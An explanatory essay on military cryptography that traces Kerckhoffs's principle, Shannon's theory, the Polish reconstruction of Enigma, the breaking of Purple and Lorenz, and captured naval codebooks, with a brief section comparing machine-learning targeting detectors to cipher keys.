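# Captured Cipher Machines and Codebooks: What They Teach About Keeping Military Designs Secret

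## What does it mean to assume that the enemy knows the design?

Armed forces encipher their messages because they expect an enemy to intercept them. They also have to expect the enemy to learn how their ciphers work. Crews abandon ships with the books still aboard, clerks sell documents, and mathematicians have reconstructed machines they had never seen. Cryptographers call the loss of a secret to an enemy a compromise, whether or not the owner knows about it. Their standard precaution is to require that a cipher stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, one small secret that its users can change. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born teacher of German in Paris, who set it out in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire* ("Military Cryptography").

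Machine-learning models that find and identify targets are a newer kind of military design that an enemy can capture, steal or reconstruct. When an enemy gets the design of a cipher machine, the owner changes the key. It is much less obvious what the owner of a targeting model should change, and a precise account of what a key does helps explain why.

### Codes, ciphers and keys

A code replaces words or phrases according to their meaning. The sender looks up each one in a codebook, where "regiment" might be listed as 2734, and sends the number. A cipher works on the letters of a message (or the bits, in a modern system), regardless of what they mean.

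A cipher has a design and a key. The design is everything that stays the same when the key changes, such as the rule for scrambling letters or the wiring of a machine. The key determines which of the many possible scramblings the correspondents are using. On Enigma, the rotor machine of the German forces, the wiring inside the rotors was part of the design, and the key was the machine's settings for the day. The operator took these from a key list, a printed sheet of daily settings.

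A keyword cipher from Kerckhoffs shows the division on a small scale. The method is open to everybody. Number the letters of the keyword by their alphabetical order, write out the ordinary alphabet in rows as long as the keyword, and rearrange each row according to the numbers. His keyword was Champigny, which gives 2 4 1 6 8 5 3 7 9. The first row, ABCDEFGHI, therefore becomes BDAFHECGI, and the full substitution is:

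```
plain    abcdefghi  jklmnopqr  stuvwxyz
cipher   BDAFHECGI  KMJOQNLPR  TVSXZWUY
```

"Hold the bridge" becomes GNJFV GHDRI FCH, with the spaces removed and the letters grouped in fives, as telegraph offices counted them. An enemy may have the printed instructions and still not know which alphabet is in use. If a prisoner reveals the keyword, the correspondents can agree on another, such as Rouen, without printing or delivering anything. Using the same steps, they then send the same order as JLMAQ JBCTF AHB.

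The owner of a plain code has no separate key to change. An enemy who has the codebook can read every message encoded with it, past and future, until the owner compiles a new book and gets a copy to every user. Many services therefore enciphered their code groups before sending them. For example, if the code group for "regiment" is 2734 and the clerk adds a secret number, 5108, he sends 7842. The secret number is now the key, and the book is part of the design. But an enemy who has the book and correctly guesses that 7842 means "regiment" can subtract 2734 to find the key. If the clerk added the same number throughout, the enemy can then read the rest of the message.

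### What Kerckhoffs asked for

For centuries messengers had carried secret dispatches between a few correspondents, and codebooks suited that traffic well. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, describes how the telegraph changed the problem from protecting a message to protecting a whole system of communication, used by many people at several levels of command. France had also just lost the war of 1870 against Prussia, in which the army in besieged Paris could not correspond securely with the generals in the provinces.

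In 1883 the French army mostly confined ciphers to its commanders in chief. General Lewal, a former head of the staff college, wanted to issue one to every general, regimental commander and commander of a column or post. Kerckhoffs agreed with him and thought the codebook was the obstacle. He argued that if a system depends on secrecy and too many people hold it, any engagement in which one of them takes part can compromise it, even if no clerk takes a bribe. He had a precedent from Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. But doing without ciphers was no better. In 1814, when ciphers had fallen out of use, Napoleon's ministers ordered his garrisons home in unencrypted French, and the enemy seized most of the dispatches.

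A cipher for a few people exchanging letters for a while can be almost anything ingenious. A method meant to serve a whole army for an unlimited time had to satisfy six requirements:

1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. "It is necessary that it not demand secrecy," in the English translation that Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, reproduce, "and that it may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands."
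3. The correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it whenever they like.
4. The system must suit the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to work it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long series of rules to remember.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" in the second requirement to refer to the material part of the system, not the key. The material part consists of the tables, the dictionaries and any mechanical apparatus, which soldiers carry and lose.

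The second requirement is the famous one, and it depends on the third. Once the designer assumes that the enemy has the machine and the manual, security depends entirely on the key. If the users cannot replace the key, losing it once makes the system useless, just as losing a codebook would. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who cite the principle often forget the requirement that the key be replaceable. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, reads the two requirements together as advice to give any security system few secrets and make them easy to replace. Guillot argues that the secret should be whatever is easiest to change after a leak. Generating and sending out a new key is easier than developing, testing and distributing a new design for hardware that thousands of people use.

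Kerckhoffs himself had limited faith in changing keys. Some of his contemporaries held that a military cipher only needed to resist for three or four hours, since orders go stale, and that the freedom to change keys took care of any remaining risk. He disagreed, because the commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that is still valuable days later. An enemy who has worked out the key to one message can also read every other message in that key, and during a long campaign the correspondents will not change it as promptly as planned. In the same sentence, he called the ability to change keys essential and a deceptive advantage. So the first requirement has to hold as well, and he used an anecdote to show how often it failed. During the Russo-Turkish war, a military attaché's telegram reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who knew the key was away.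 The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and the son had the text within a few hours.

Under this principle, a designer assumes that the enemy knows the cipher, but an army may still keep it secret. Guillot makes this point and notes that armed forces do keep their methods secret. Kerckhoffs himself preferred openness. He wanted the ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in the military schools and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. Yet at the end of his study he praised a new device then before the army's telegraph commission. In his view the device met all his requirements, but he declined on grounds of propriety to describe it. The principle does not address whether keeping a sound design secret adds any protection.

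### Shannon's version

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the assumption an exact form in 1949. His paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁ to Tₘ, each of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E. The key is the index *i* of the transformation being used. The sender computes E = Tᵢ(M), and the receiver, who knows *i*, applies the inverse to recover M. The enemy knows the entire family and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not *i* itself. In the keyword example, the family consists of all the alphabets that the method can produce, and the keyword selects one.

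Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system". He admitted that he did so partly for mathematical convenience, and he expected readers to object that real codebreakers often start out ignorant of the system in front of them. He replied first that his definition of a system already allows for such ignorance. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher he is looking at, the choice of type counts as part of the key. Second, he argued that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the owner of any system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually, even if it is a new invention that the enemy could not have thought to look for.

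The second reply is the one that matters to an army. On that view, a design may stay secret for a time, but an army should not build anything that stops working once the enemy learns the design. *Codes and Ciphers*, a text among the papers of the American cryptologist William Friedman, likewise says that an enemy who knows the general system should still be unable to read a properly enciphered message without the specific key.

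The definition also implies that secrecy depends on the enemy not knowing which of the possible keys the sender chose. Shannon called a system with only one possible key a degenerate case with no secrecy, since the enemy and the rightful receiver know the same things. Even a large number of possible keys does not guarantee secrecy. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to substitute one alphabet for another, yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough in principle to leave only one plausible reading. Each letter is always replaced by the same substitute, so the patterns of English remain in the intercepted text and can be used to rule out the other keys.

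### What a detector is made of

A detector is a machine-learning model that finds and classifies objects in sensor data. Given an aerial photograph, it typically returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how confident the model is. Its architecture is the arrangement of calculations, usually in many layers, that turns pixels into boxes. Its weights are the numbers, often many millions of them, that determine what those calculations output for any input. Engineers assemble training data, in this case images in which people have marked the objects, and a training program adjusts the weights step by step until the model's output comes close to the marks. Training the same architecture on different images produces different weights and different mistakes. A drone or missile that runs its detector on board carries a copy of the weights.

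An enemy can cause some mistakes on purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. In the usual laboratory version, the attacker starts with an image x that the model correctly labels as y, then looks for an altered image x′ that the model labels as something else, while keeping the distance between x and x′ below a small limit ε. On one common measure of distance, no pixel may change by more than ε, so a person would see the same picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow model of real threats. It also assumes that the attacker can edit the pixels. Somebody hiding a truck from a drone cannot edit the drone's image and must work with paint, netting and the outline of the truck.

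An attacker's method depends on what he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the output furthest towards a mistake. In a black-box attack, he doesn't know the model's internals, but he may be able to query it by feeding it inputs and observing the answers. An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute, called a surrogate model, on similar images or on the answers to his queries. He makes adversarial examples using his white-box access to the surrogate, then tries them on the target. If they work there too, researchers call this transfer. Transfer is hard to fit into cryptographers' usual way of thinking because it amounts to a partial break of a system whose secrets never leaked.

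Researchers in this field have explicitly adopted Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone who proposes a defence should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of how it works. They argue that a defence that survives white-box attack will also survive black-box attack, but not necessarily the reverse. They allow the defender a small secret, like an encryption key, under two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, which is Kerckhoffs's third requirement. And an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract the secret from its answers, just as a codebreaker must not be able to work out a key from intercepted messages.

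The architecture of a detector is plainly part of the design, but the weights are harder to classify. They differ from a cipher key in how they can be replaced, though both are strings of numbers that an attacker is worse off without. The owner of a cipher can draw a new key at random without weakening the cipher, but random weights would make a detector useless. Good weights come from training data, and replacing them requires more training, testing, and distribution to every unit in the field. Even that may not undo the loss if attacks on the old model also work on the new one. Under Shannon's definition, a detector with one fixed set of weights resembles the degenerate cipher with a single transformation, although the comparison is loose because a detector has no message to hide and the enemy supplies part of its input. Engineers might conceivably build some further secret into a detector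 to serve as its key. Otherwise, it is unclear what the owner of a captured detector has that is small, that the enemy cannot work out from the captured copy, and that the owner can replace as easily as two officers replace Champigny with Rouen.

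## How did Polish codebreakers reconstruct the military Enigma?

The German army planned for the loss of its Enigma machines. Marian Rejewski explains in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* that its cipher specialists had counted the possible keys and concluded that an enemy who captured a machine still could not read any messages. In the winter of 1932–33, Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician in the Polish General Staff's Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the military Enigma without having seen one. A Warsaw factory then built copies, which the Bureau used to read German messages, and the Germans had no missing machine to alert them.

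### The parts of the machine

Enigma was the size of a portable typewriter. It had 26 keys and, instead of type, 26 small lamps. When the operator pressed a key, a current ran through the machine and lit the lamp of a different letter, which he wrote down.

The current first reached the plugboard, a panel of 26 sockets on the front. If a cord joined A and M, current arriving at A left at M, and vice versa. The current then passed through the entry wheel, a fixed ring of contacts, to the three rotors. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on each face, joined by irregular internal wiring so that current entering at one letter left at another. After the third rotor, the current reached the reflector, whose wires joined its 26 contacts in 13 pairs. The reflector sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, then through the entry wheel and plugboard to a lamp.

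Each keystroke also turned the right-hand rotor one place, so the substitution changed with every letter. A notch on a movable ring around that rotor made the middle rotor step, normally once every 26 letters, and the left-hand rotor moved even less often.

| Part, with Rejewski's symbol | Fixed by the design | Set by the key |
|---|---|---|
| Plugboard (S) | The sockets | Which six pairs of letters to swap |
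| Entry wheel (H) | The order of its contacts | Nothing |
| Rotors (N, M and L, from right to left) | The wiring inside each | Their order, their starting positions and the positions of their rings |
| Reflector (R) | The wiring of its 13 pairs | Nothing |

The reflector made the machine convenient to use. If pressing T lit Z, then pressing Z at the same rotor position lit T, so the receiver could decipher a message by setting his machine the same way and typing in the ciphertext. But the reflector also meant that at each position Enigma only swapped the letters in 13 pairs, and Rejewski's solution depended on this.

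### What anyone could buy

Most of the Enigma's design was public. Durand-Richard and Guillot describe in *From Poznań to Bletchley Park* how several inventors patented rotor machines at almost the same time around the end of the First World War. One was Arthur Scherbius, the German engineer whose company sold the Enigma to businesses. His first two models were too expensive to sell well. The third was portable and had the three rotors, lamps and reflector that the army's version kept.

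According to the book *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, the British bought a commercial Enigma in 1925, and Hugh Foss devised a method for breaking it in 1927. The Poles came across one by accident, when a German firm asked Warsaw customs to return a parcel of "radio equipment" unopened. The firm was so insistent that the customs officers called in the Cipher Bureau, whose staff examined the machine over a weekend and carefully repacked it. The Bureau then bought one legally.

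The commercial model showed the codebreakers how an Enigma worked, but the military machine also had a plugboard, different rotor wiring, and a different order of contacts on its entry wheel. A single rotor can be wired in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, as many as there are substitution alphabets, and the factory could supply each customer with a different set of rotors. But Rejewski points out that all the military machines needed identical wiring so that any operator could correspond with any other. He estimated that there were 100,000 to 200,000 of these machines in wartime, so the army could not change the wiring from one day to the next.

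Public knowledge was enough to break machines that stayed closer to the commercial model. In 1936 Dilly Knox, a veteran British codebreaker, developed a hand method he called "rods" for the Enigma used in the Spanish Civil War. That machine had no plugboard and kept the commercial rotor wiring and entry wheel. By 1937 he had broken the Spanish and Italian versions. A French officer, Henri Braquenié, also solved the old commercial model. Neither man could break the German army's machine.

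### What Schmidt sold

Hans-Thilo Schmidt was a civilian employee of the German army's cipher office. His brother, a lieutenant colonel, had found him the job after Schmidt failed in business. In the summer of 1931 Schmidt wrote to French intelligence offering documents for sale, and on 8 November he met its agents in Verviers, Belgium. Captain Gustave Bertrand, who ran the section that obtained foreign ciphers, paid him 10,000 marks and photographed two manuals, one on operating the military Enigma and the other on setting its keys. Over the following years Schmidt also sold lists of daily keys. The main documents survive in the French army's archives, and Jean-François Bouchaudy's *Enigma: the spoils of Gustave Bertrand* (2020) analyses them one by one.

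The manuals revealed the plugboard and the operating procedure. *The German cipher machine Enigma* (Vestergaard) notes that they did not give the wiring of the rotors. Without the wiring, even a key list is useless, because the rotor positions it lists only work with correctly wired rotors.

Bertrand's colleagues in the French cipher service told him that they could do nothing against the machine, even with his documents. The British replied within weeks that the papers were not valuable enough to justify sharing the cost. Both were judging only the manuals, because the key lists that Rejewski later used were for September and October 1932 and did not yet exist. Durand-Richard and Guillot record that the British cut themselves off from Schmidt's later deliveries by declining to pay.

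The French had less excuse, since they went on receiving the material. Foucrier (2023), in *Why the French military cryptanalysis failed to break Enigma*, found that the head of the army's cipher section considered Enigma unassailable and had the intercepted messages thrown away. Some of the harshest testimony comes from Bertrand, who ran a rival office and despised the section, but the personnel files Foucrier examined support his account. The section recruited from serving and reserve officers. Its head was a cavalryman with a law degree, and its most highly praised cryptologist was a former infantryman with no advanced education. The Polish Cipher Bureau sought out mathematicians instead. In 1929 it ran a course for mathematics students at the University of Poznań, where German was widely spoken, and it later hired the three best: Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski.

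### Three letters, enciphered twice

Rejewski began work on Enigma in the autumn of 1932 with a commercial machine and each day's intercepted messages. He exploited the procedure operators used to tell the receiver where to set the rotors at the start of a message.

The second manual contained a worked example in which the daily key included the rotor position FOL. The clerk set his rotors to FOL, chose a three-letter message key, ABL, and typed it twice. The lamps showed PKPJXI, which he sent at the head of the message. He then turned the rotors to ABL and enciphered the text. The receiver, with his own rotors at FOL, typed PKPJXI, got ABLABL, and knew to set his rotors to ABL to decipher the text. The clerk enciphered the message key twice so that the receiver could detect errors caused by a poor radio signal.

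Every clerk on the network enciphered his three-letter message key twice, from the same starting position that day, so they all used the same six substitutions for the resulting six letters. Rejewski called these substitutions A, B, C, D, E and F. He didn't know any of them, but he knew that the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same hidden letter. Suppose a message began with the letter D and had V in fourth place. Because A swaps letters in pairs, applying it to the letter D would give back the hidden letter, and applying substitution D to that hidden letter would give V. Each message therefore showed him one entry in the combined substitution "A, then D", which mathematicians call the product AD. The second and fifth letters gave him an entry in BE, and the third and sixth gave him one in CF. About 60 to 80 messages were enough to fill in all three tables.

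An alphabet of eight letters is enough to show what he did next. Suppose that a day's messages give this table for AD:

```
first letter     a b c d e f g h
fourth letter    d a e b g f c h
```

Follow a letter through the table. The letter a leads to d, d leads to b, and b leads back to a, which makes a cycle, written (a d b). The others are (c e g), (f) and (h). There are two cycles of three letters and two of one, and this pairing is no accident. Say that the hidden substitutions are these:

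```
A    a-c   d-g   b-e   f-h
D    c-d   g-b   e-a   f-h
```

Alternating swaps from A and D takes us from a to c, d, g, b, e and back to a, forming a ring of six letters. Applying A and then D moves a letter two places along the ring, so a goes to d and then to b. A letter that starts at c moves around the ring in the opposite direction, to e and then to g. Every such ring splits into two cycles of equal length. Rejewski (1980) proves the general theorem in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* and also uses its converse, which lets a codebreaker work backwards from the cycles to the swaps.

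To do so, he writes one cycle forwards and its partner backwards underneath:

```
a d b
c g e
```

The columns give the swaps in A. Pairing each lower letter with the upper letter to its right gives the swaps in D, with the last lower letter paired with the first upper letter. The lower row could also start at g or at e, so there are three possible solutions. On Rejewski's example day, AD had paired cycles of ten, two and one letters, BE had nine, three and one, and CF had thirteen, which allows 20 × 27 × 13, or 7,020, combinations.

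The clerks' habits reduced these to one. Rejewski guessed that some of them would choose message keys such as aaa. On his example day, a and s each formed a cycle of one letter in AD, so an enciphered aaa had to begin with s. Three messages did, but he could rule out two of them because their second letters were in a nine-letter cycle of BE, whereas a was in a three-letter cycle. The third began SYX SCW and fitted in every position. When Rejewski assumed that it stood for aaa, many other messages turned out to have the keys bbb and ccc. The Germans later prohibited triple letters, and the clerks started avoiding any repetition, which he found just as useful.

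He now had all six substitutions and could recover every clerk's message key. He still could not read the messages, because he had no military Enigma to set to those keys.

### Solving for the wiring

Rejewski could now write down what the current did inside the machine. In his notation, a product runs from left to right, and a raised −1 means the same wiring in the opposite direction. P stands for the step from each letter to the next, a to b and so on, and takes care of the rotation of the right-hand rotor. For the first letter,

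A = S H P N P⁻¹ M L R L⁻¹ M⁻¹ P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

For the second letter P becomes P², and so on up to P⁶. The middle and left-hand rotors usually stayed still during these six keystrokes. The middle one moved partway through on about one day in five, and *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* points out that the method needs the other days. On those days the whole middle section, M L R L⁻¹ M⁻¹, was the same in all six equations, so Rejewski replaced it with a single unknown, Q:

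```
A = S H P  N P⁻¹ Q P  N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹
B = S H P² N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹ P⁻² H⁻¹ S⁻¹
...
F = S H P⁶ N P⁻⁶ Q P⁶ N⁻¹ P⁻⁶ H⁻¹ S⁻¹
```

Rejewski knew A to F from the traffic and P by definition. He did not know the plugboard S, the entry wheel H, the right-hand rotor N or the section Q. He assumed that the entry wheel matched the commercial machine's, which left three unknowns. In December 1932, his superiors gave him photographs of Schmidt's key lists for September and October, which included the plugboard connections for every day. He could then move S and H to the known side of each equation.

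That left two unknowns. Cancelling the outermost powers of P gave him six known permutations, U to Z:

```
U = N P⁻¹ Q P  N⁻¹
V = N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹
W = N P⁻³ Q P³ N⁻¹
```

and so on. Multiplying neighbours together produced UV, VW, WX, XY and YZ, and here the algebra becomes useful, because

VW = (N P N⁻¹)⁻¹ (UV) (N P N⁻¹)

VW is UV with its letters relabelled, and N P N⁻¹ is the rule for relabelling them. The same rule turns VW into WX. Relabelling doesn't change the lengths of the cycles, so Rejewski could write the cycles of UV above cycles of the same length in VW and read off a possible rule. If (a d b) stood above (c e g), for example, the rule might send a to c, d to e and b to g, or it might start the lower cycle at e or g instead. There were dozens of possible rules. He did the same with VW and WX, and the true rule was the one that appeared in both lists. Comparing it with P gave him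 the rotor's wiring, except for how far one face was turned relative to the other, which he settled later. He needed to use the products because U and V are each made up of 13 swaps, and comparing them directly would have left about 51 trillion ways to line them up.

In practice the method failed, because the products did not all have cycles of the same lengths, as they should have. Rejewski suspected that the middle rotor had moved, so he tried other days, with the same result. The Bureau was again considering whether to abandon Enigma when he realised that he might be wrong about the entry wheel. He had assumed that its contacts followed the order of the keyboard (QWERTZUIO and so on), as they did on the commercial machine. He guessed that the army had connected them in alphabetical order instead, and the first trial worked. He judged that the commercial machine, bought to make the job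 easier, had seriously impeded it.

Knox may have had the same trouble. When the Polish, French and British codebreakers met near Warsaw in July 1939, he first asked how the entry wheel was connected, and his niece's biography describes his fury at the simple answer. Rejewski believed the entry wheel had defeated the British. It can't have been the only reason, since they also lacked the key lists that had let him remove the plugboard's effect.

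At the time, the Germans changed the order of the rotors once a quarter. September and October fall in different quarters, so the two lists put different rotors in the right-hand position, and Rejewski could recover the wiring of both. The third rotor and the reflector were then not difficult to work out. He checked the details by deciphering parts of real messages, and the manual's worked example also helped him. Frode Weierud, on his website Crypto Cellar, shows that the example was a genuine 90-letter encipherment of a message about a column of enemy infantry, printed with its plaintext and complete key. He calls this a serious security blunder. Later editions used a fictitious example.

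Rejewski later found a method that worked in theory without the stolen keys. It required two days with the same or similar rotor settings but different plugboard connections. There were 105,456 combinations of rotor order and starting position, so if each day's setting were random, he would have needed about 380 days of messages for an even chance of an exact match, and then much more calculation. He doubted that the head of the Bureau would have waited that long, and he concluded that the intelligence material was decisive. He had little reason to exaggerate its importance, since it took some of the credit from his own mathematics.

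The key lists had already expired when they reached Rejewski, but they were still useful because the rotors had the same wiring in December as in September. The old messages, combined with their keys, were a record of what that wiring did. An army normally treats a replaced key as a danger only to the messages sent while it was in force, but Schmidt's expired keys also exposed the rotor wiring, which the Germans could not easily replace.

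### Why so many keys did not protect the messages

A. Ray Miller calculated that an enemy who did not know the wiring would face about 3 × 10¹¹⁴ possible configurations, assuming the rotors and reflector could have any wiring and the operator could use any number of cords. This is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Nearly all of these possibilities come from the wiring, which the Germans fixed once for every machine, so a codebreaker who had worked it out had far fewer configurations to consider each day.

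For an enemy who knows the wiring, Miller gets about 1 × 10²³. He bases this on typical wartime practice, with ten plugboard cords and three rotors chosen from a set of five:

| Part of the key | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Plugboard, ten cords | 150,738,274,937,250 |
| Choice and order of rotors | 60 |
| Starting positions | 17,576 |
| Ring positions that affect the stepping | 676 |

The same calculation gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ settings for the six cords and three rotors of 1932. Even that looks like ample protection. At a trillion trials per second, trying every wartime setting would take about 3,400 years.

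These totals multiply the possibilities for each part of the key, however, so they describe the attacker's work only if he has to get every part right at once. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most 40 trials. Enigma had a similar weakness. The plugboard accounted for most of the possible keys, but it did not affect the lengths of the cycles in AD, BE and CF. In the eight-letter example, a cord joining a and f would turn (a d b)(c e g)(f)(h) into (f d b)(c e g)(a)(h), which still has two cycles of three letters and two of one. A codebreaker could therefore use the cycle lengths to find the rotor setting among 105,456 possibilities, then work out the plugboard.

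The Poles built a device called a cyclometer, containing two linked sets of rotors, to catalogue the cycle lengths for every rotor position. Recording all 105,456 positions took more than a year. After that they could look up the day's cycle lengths in a card file, and Rejewski says that finding the key took 10 or 15 minutes. Before they had the catalogue, they used a slower method that relied on six cords leaving 14 of the 26 letters unchanged. They found the ring positions separately, by looking for messages that began with ANX, from the German *an* ("to") followed by an X for the space. In a two-week test in early 1938, the Bureau deciphered about three-quarters of the Enigma messages it intercepted.

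The Germans kept changing the machine and its procedures, and some changes hurt the Poles more than others. In November 1937 they replaced the reflector, and the Poles had to recover its wiring and compile the catalogue again. In September 1938 they stopped giving all the clerks the same starting position for enciphering message keys, which made the catalogue useless for army messages. But the clerks still enciphered the message key twice, and within weeks Rejewski and Zygalski had each found a new method that exploited the repetition. Then, in December, the Germans issued two additional rotors. The security service of the Nazi party received them too but kept to the old procedure, and the Poles used its messages to work out the new wiring. But the number of rotor orders had risen from six to 60, so the Poles now needed ten times as much equipment. For the army's messages, they could find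 the key only on the one day in ten when all three original rotors were in use.

So even a change to the design protected the Germans only temporarily, by making the search take more work. In July 1939 the Poles gave the French and British their methods and reconstructed machines. The British could commit many more people and much more equipment. Their wartime machines, the bombes, tested rotor settings against guessed passages of plaintext. Like the Poles, the British did not have to try all the plugboard connections, because the bombe ruled out most wrong rotor settings by tracing the contradictions they led to.

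### Purple and Lorenz

American and British codebreakers reconstructed two other machines without a spy like Schmidt. In both cases they obtained some of the plaintext as well as the intercepted messages, although these successes are often described as relying on intercepts alone.

Purple was the American name for a machine that the Japanese Foreign Ministry introduced in 1939 for its most important embassies. William Friedman's team in the US Army had already solved its predecessor, Red, which enciphered six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty. Purple kept this division. The team soon worked out how the group of six behaved, which gave them scattered letters of plaintext. They filled in more from the formal openings of diplomatic notes and from messages that Tokyo also sent in systems they could read. They then searched for regularities in how the other twenty letters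 changed, and in September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan, a member of the team, found the repeating pattern they needed. The team built a working equivalent from telephone switches without having seen the original. Like the Poles, they had started from an earlier machine, though Red's design was a better guide to Purple than the commercial Enigma's entry wheel had been to the German army's.

Lorenz, which the British called Tunny, enciphered teleprinter messages between senior German headquarters. It represented each letter as five on-or-off signals and added a stream of key letters, K, to the message, M, using a form of addition in which adding the same thing twice cancels it out. On 30 August 1941 an operator sent a message of nearly 4,000 letters. When the receiving station asked for it again, he retyped it with small differences but used the same machine settings. The British therefore had M₁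 + K and M₂ + K, and adding them removed the key and left M₁ + M₂. John Tiltman worked out both texts by guessing, then subtracted one from its cipher to get the key stream. Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, wrote out one of the key stream's five signals in rows of different lengths and found a pattern that repeated every 41 places, which suggested a wheel with 41 positions. By early 1942 he and his colleagues had deduced all twelve wheels. The British did not see a Lorenz machine until the end of the war.

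An accidental repetition thus gave the British what Schmidt had given Rejewski, a long sample of the machine's behaviour with some of the unknowns removed. But much less of Lorenz was fixed. An Enigma rotor's wiring was permanent, whereas a Lorenz operator could set each of 501 small cams around the wheels to be active or inactive, so the wheel patterns were part of the key. By late 1944 the Germans were changing these patterns every day. Knowing the machine's structure let the British start work on a message, but they still had to recover the patterns and the starting positions. Good, Michie and Timms's *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (2015), written as an internal report in 1945, concentrates on the statistical methods for attacking the cipher. The British built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to do much of this statistical work.

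## What did captured codebooks and machines give their captors?

Rejewski and Tutte reconstructed machines that they had never seen. Navies had a more direct way of learning about an enemy's ciphers, because ships run aground, sink and surrender with secret papers aboard. Boarding parties brought home four sorts of material:

- machine parts, such as rotors, whose wiring was the same throughout the service;
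- codebooks and tables, which all the users also shared but which the owner could reprint;
- key lists, which usually covered a month;
- matched messages, for which the captor had both the plain text and the enciphered version.

The value of any of these depended heavily on what the captor already had.

### The Magdeburg and Room 40

On the night of 25 August 1914, the German light cruiser *Magdeburg* ran aground off the Estonian coast while following her flagship towards the Gulf of Finland. According to HistoryNet, the fog was thick and the two ships' plotted positions differed by a mile. The Russians who took the wreck found the *Signalbuch der Kaiserlichen Marine* (SKM), the German fleet's main codebook.

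Accounts of the discovery vary. In the best-known one, a drowned signalman was still clutching the book when his body washed ashore. jproc.ca's *German SKM Code* repeats the story and notes that a 15 by 12 by 6 inch book could well have drowned him, but adds that the Russians recovered three copies. The encyclopedia article *World War I* says the Russians found the book on one of the ship's officers. The copy that went to London, number 151, shows no sign of having been in the water. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the *Signal code book* records that the Admiralty's codebreakers received it in October 1914.

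These codebreakers had only just started work in Room 40 of the Admiralty's old building. Their head, Alfred Ewing, was the navy's director of education and constructed ciphers as a hobby. His early recruits included a publisher and a translator of German theology. By the end of 1914 Room 40 had two more German naval codebooks, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online attributes much of the codebreakers' success to this good fortune.

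One was the *Handelsverkehrsbuch* (HVB), a code for communicating with merchant ships that the German squadron in East Asia also used. According to Anzac Portal's *Seizing and decoding the secret HVB codebook*, an Australian officer caught two crewmen of the steamer *Hobart* opening a concealed panel at four in the morning. A search then turned up a hidden safe containing the book and its cipher key. The other was a code for flag officers and naval attachés. The captain of the torpedo boat S119 had thrown it overboard in a lead-lined chest, as his orders required, before his ship sank off the Dutch coast. A British trawler brought the chest up in its net on 30 November, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2022).

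The SKM listed 34,304 three-letter groups, such as MUD for Nantucket. But before sending the groups, the Germans usually enciphered them using a separate substitution table as the key, and Room 40 had only the book. Charles Rotter, a naval paymaster who knew German well, worked out the table then in use. Each later table was much easier to work out than an unknown codebook would have been, because anyone with the SKM could try a possible table on a few groups and see whether the results made sense.

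In January 1915 the Admiralty learned from intercepted signals that a German squadron was heading for the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. British battlecruisers met it there and sank an armoured cruiser. *World War I* estimates that the SKM was useful for about three years and says that the British read most fleet dispatches from 1915 until the Germans introduced a variant code in 1917. That is a brief popular account, and the actual dates were probably less clear-cut. Even so, the Germans changed their tables repeatedly during those years but kept using the compromised book.

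### Why eight rotors were not enough

By August 1940 the British had the wiring of every rotor in the German navy's Enigma. The navy used the same machine as the army, but its operators chose three rotors from a set of eight instead of five. The Poles had provided the wiring of the first five. The British recovered rotors VI and VII from the crew of U-33, a submarine that sank near the Scottish island of Ailsa Craig on 12 February 1940, and captured rotor VIII that August. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* notes that nobody now knows how or where they got rotor VIII, and that they still could not break naval Enigma. The German planners had expected to lose machines, and in this case their precautions worked.

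One obstacle was the system for telling the receiver where to set his rotors. Army clerks had chosen their own message keys and enciphered them on the machine, which had given Rejewski his opening. A naval operator took his from a printed book and then disguised it by hand. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, works through an example. The operator picks the three-letter group YLA from the indicator book. He picks another group, YVT, to identify the network he is using. He writes one above the other, offset by a letter, and fills the two gaps with any letters he likes:

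```
Q Y V T
Y L A G
```

He then reads off the vertical pairs, QY, YL, VA and TG, and looks each one up in a bigram table, which gives a replacement for every pair of letters. Here they become UB, LK, RS and PW, so he sends UBLK RSPW. To find the starting position for his message, he sets his rotors to the day's basic position and types YLA. A set contained nine bigram tables, each with 676 entries, and a calendar showed which table to use each day.

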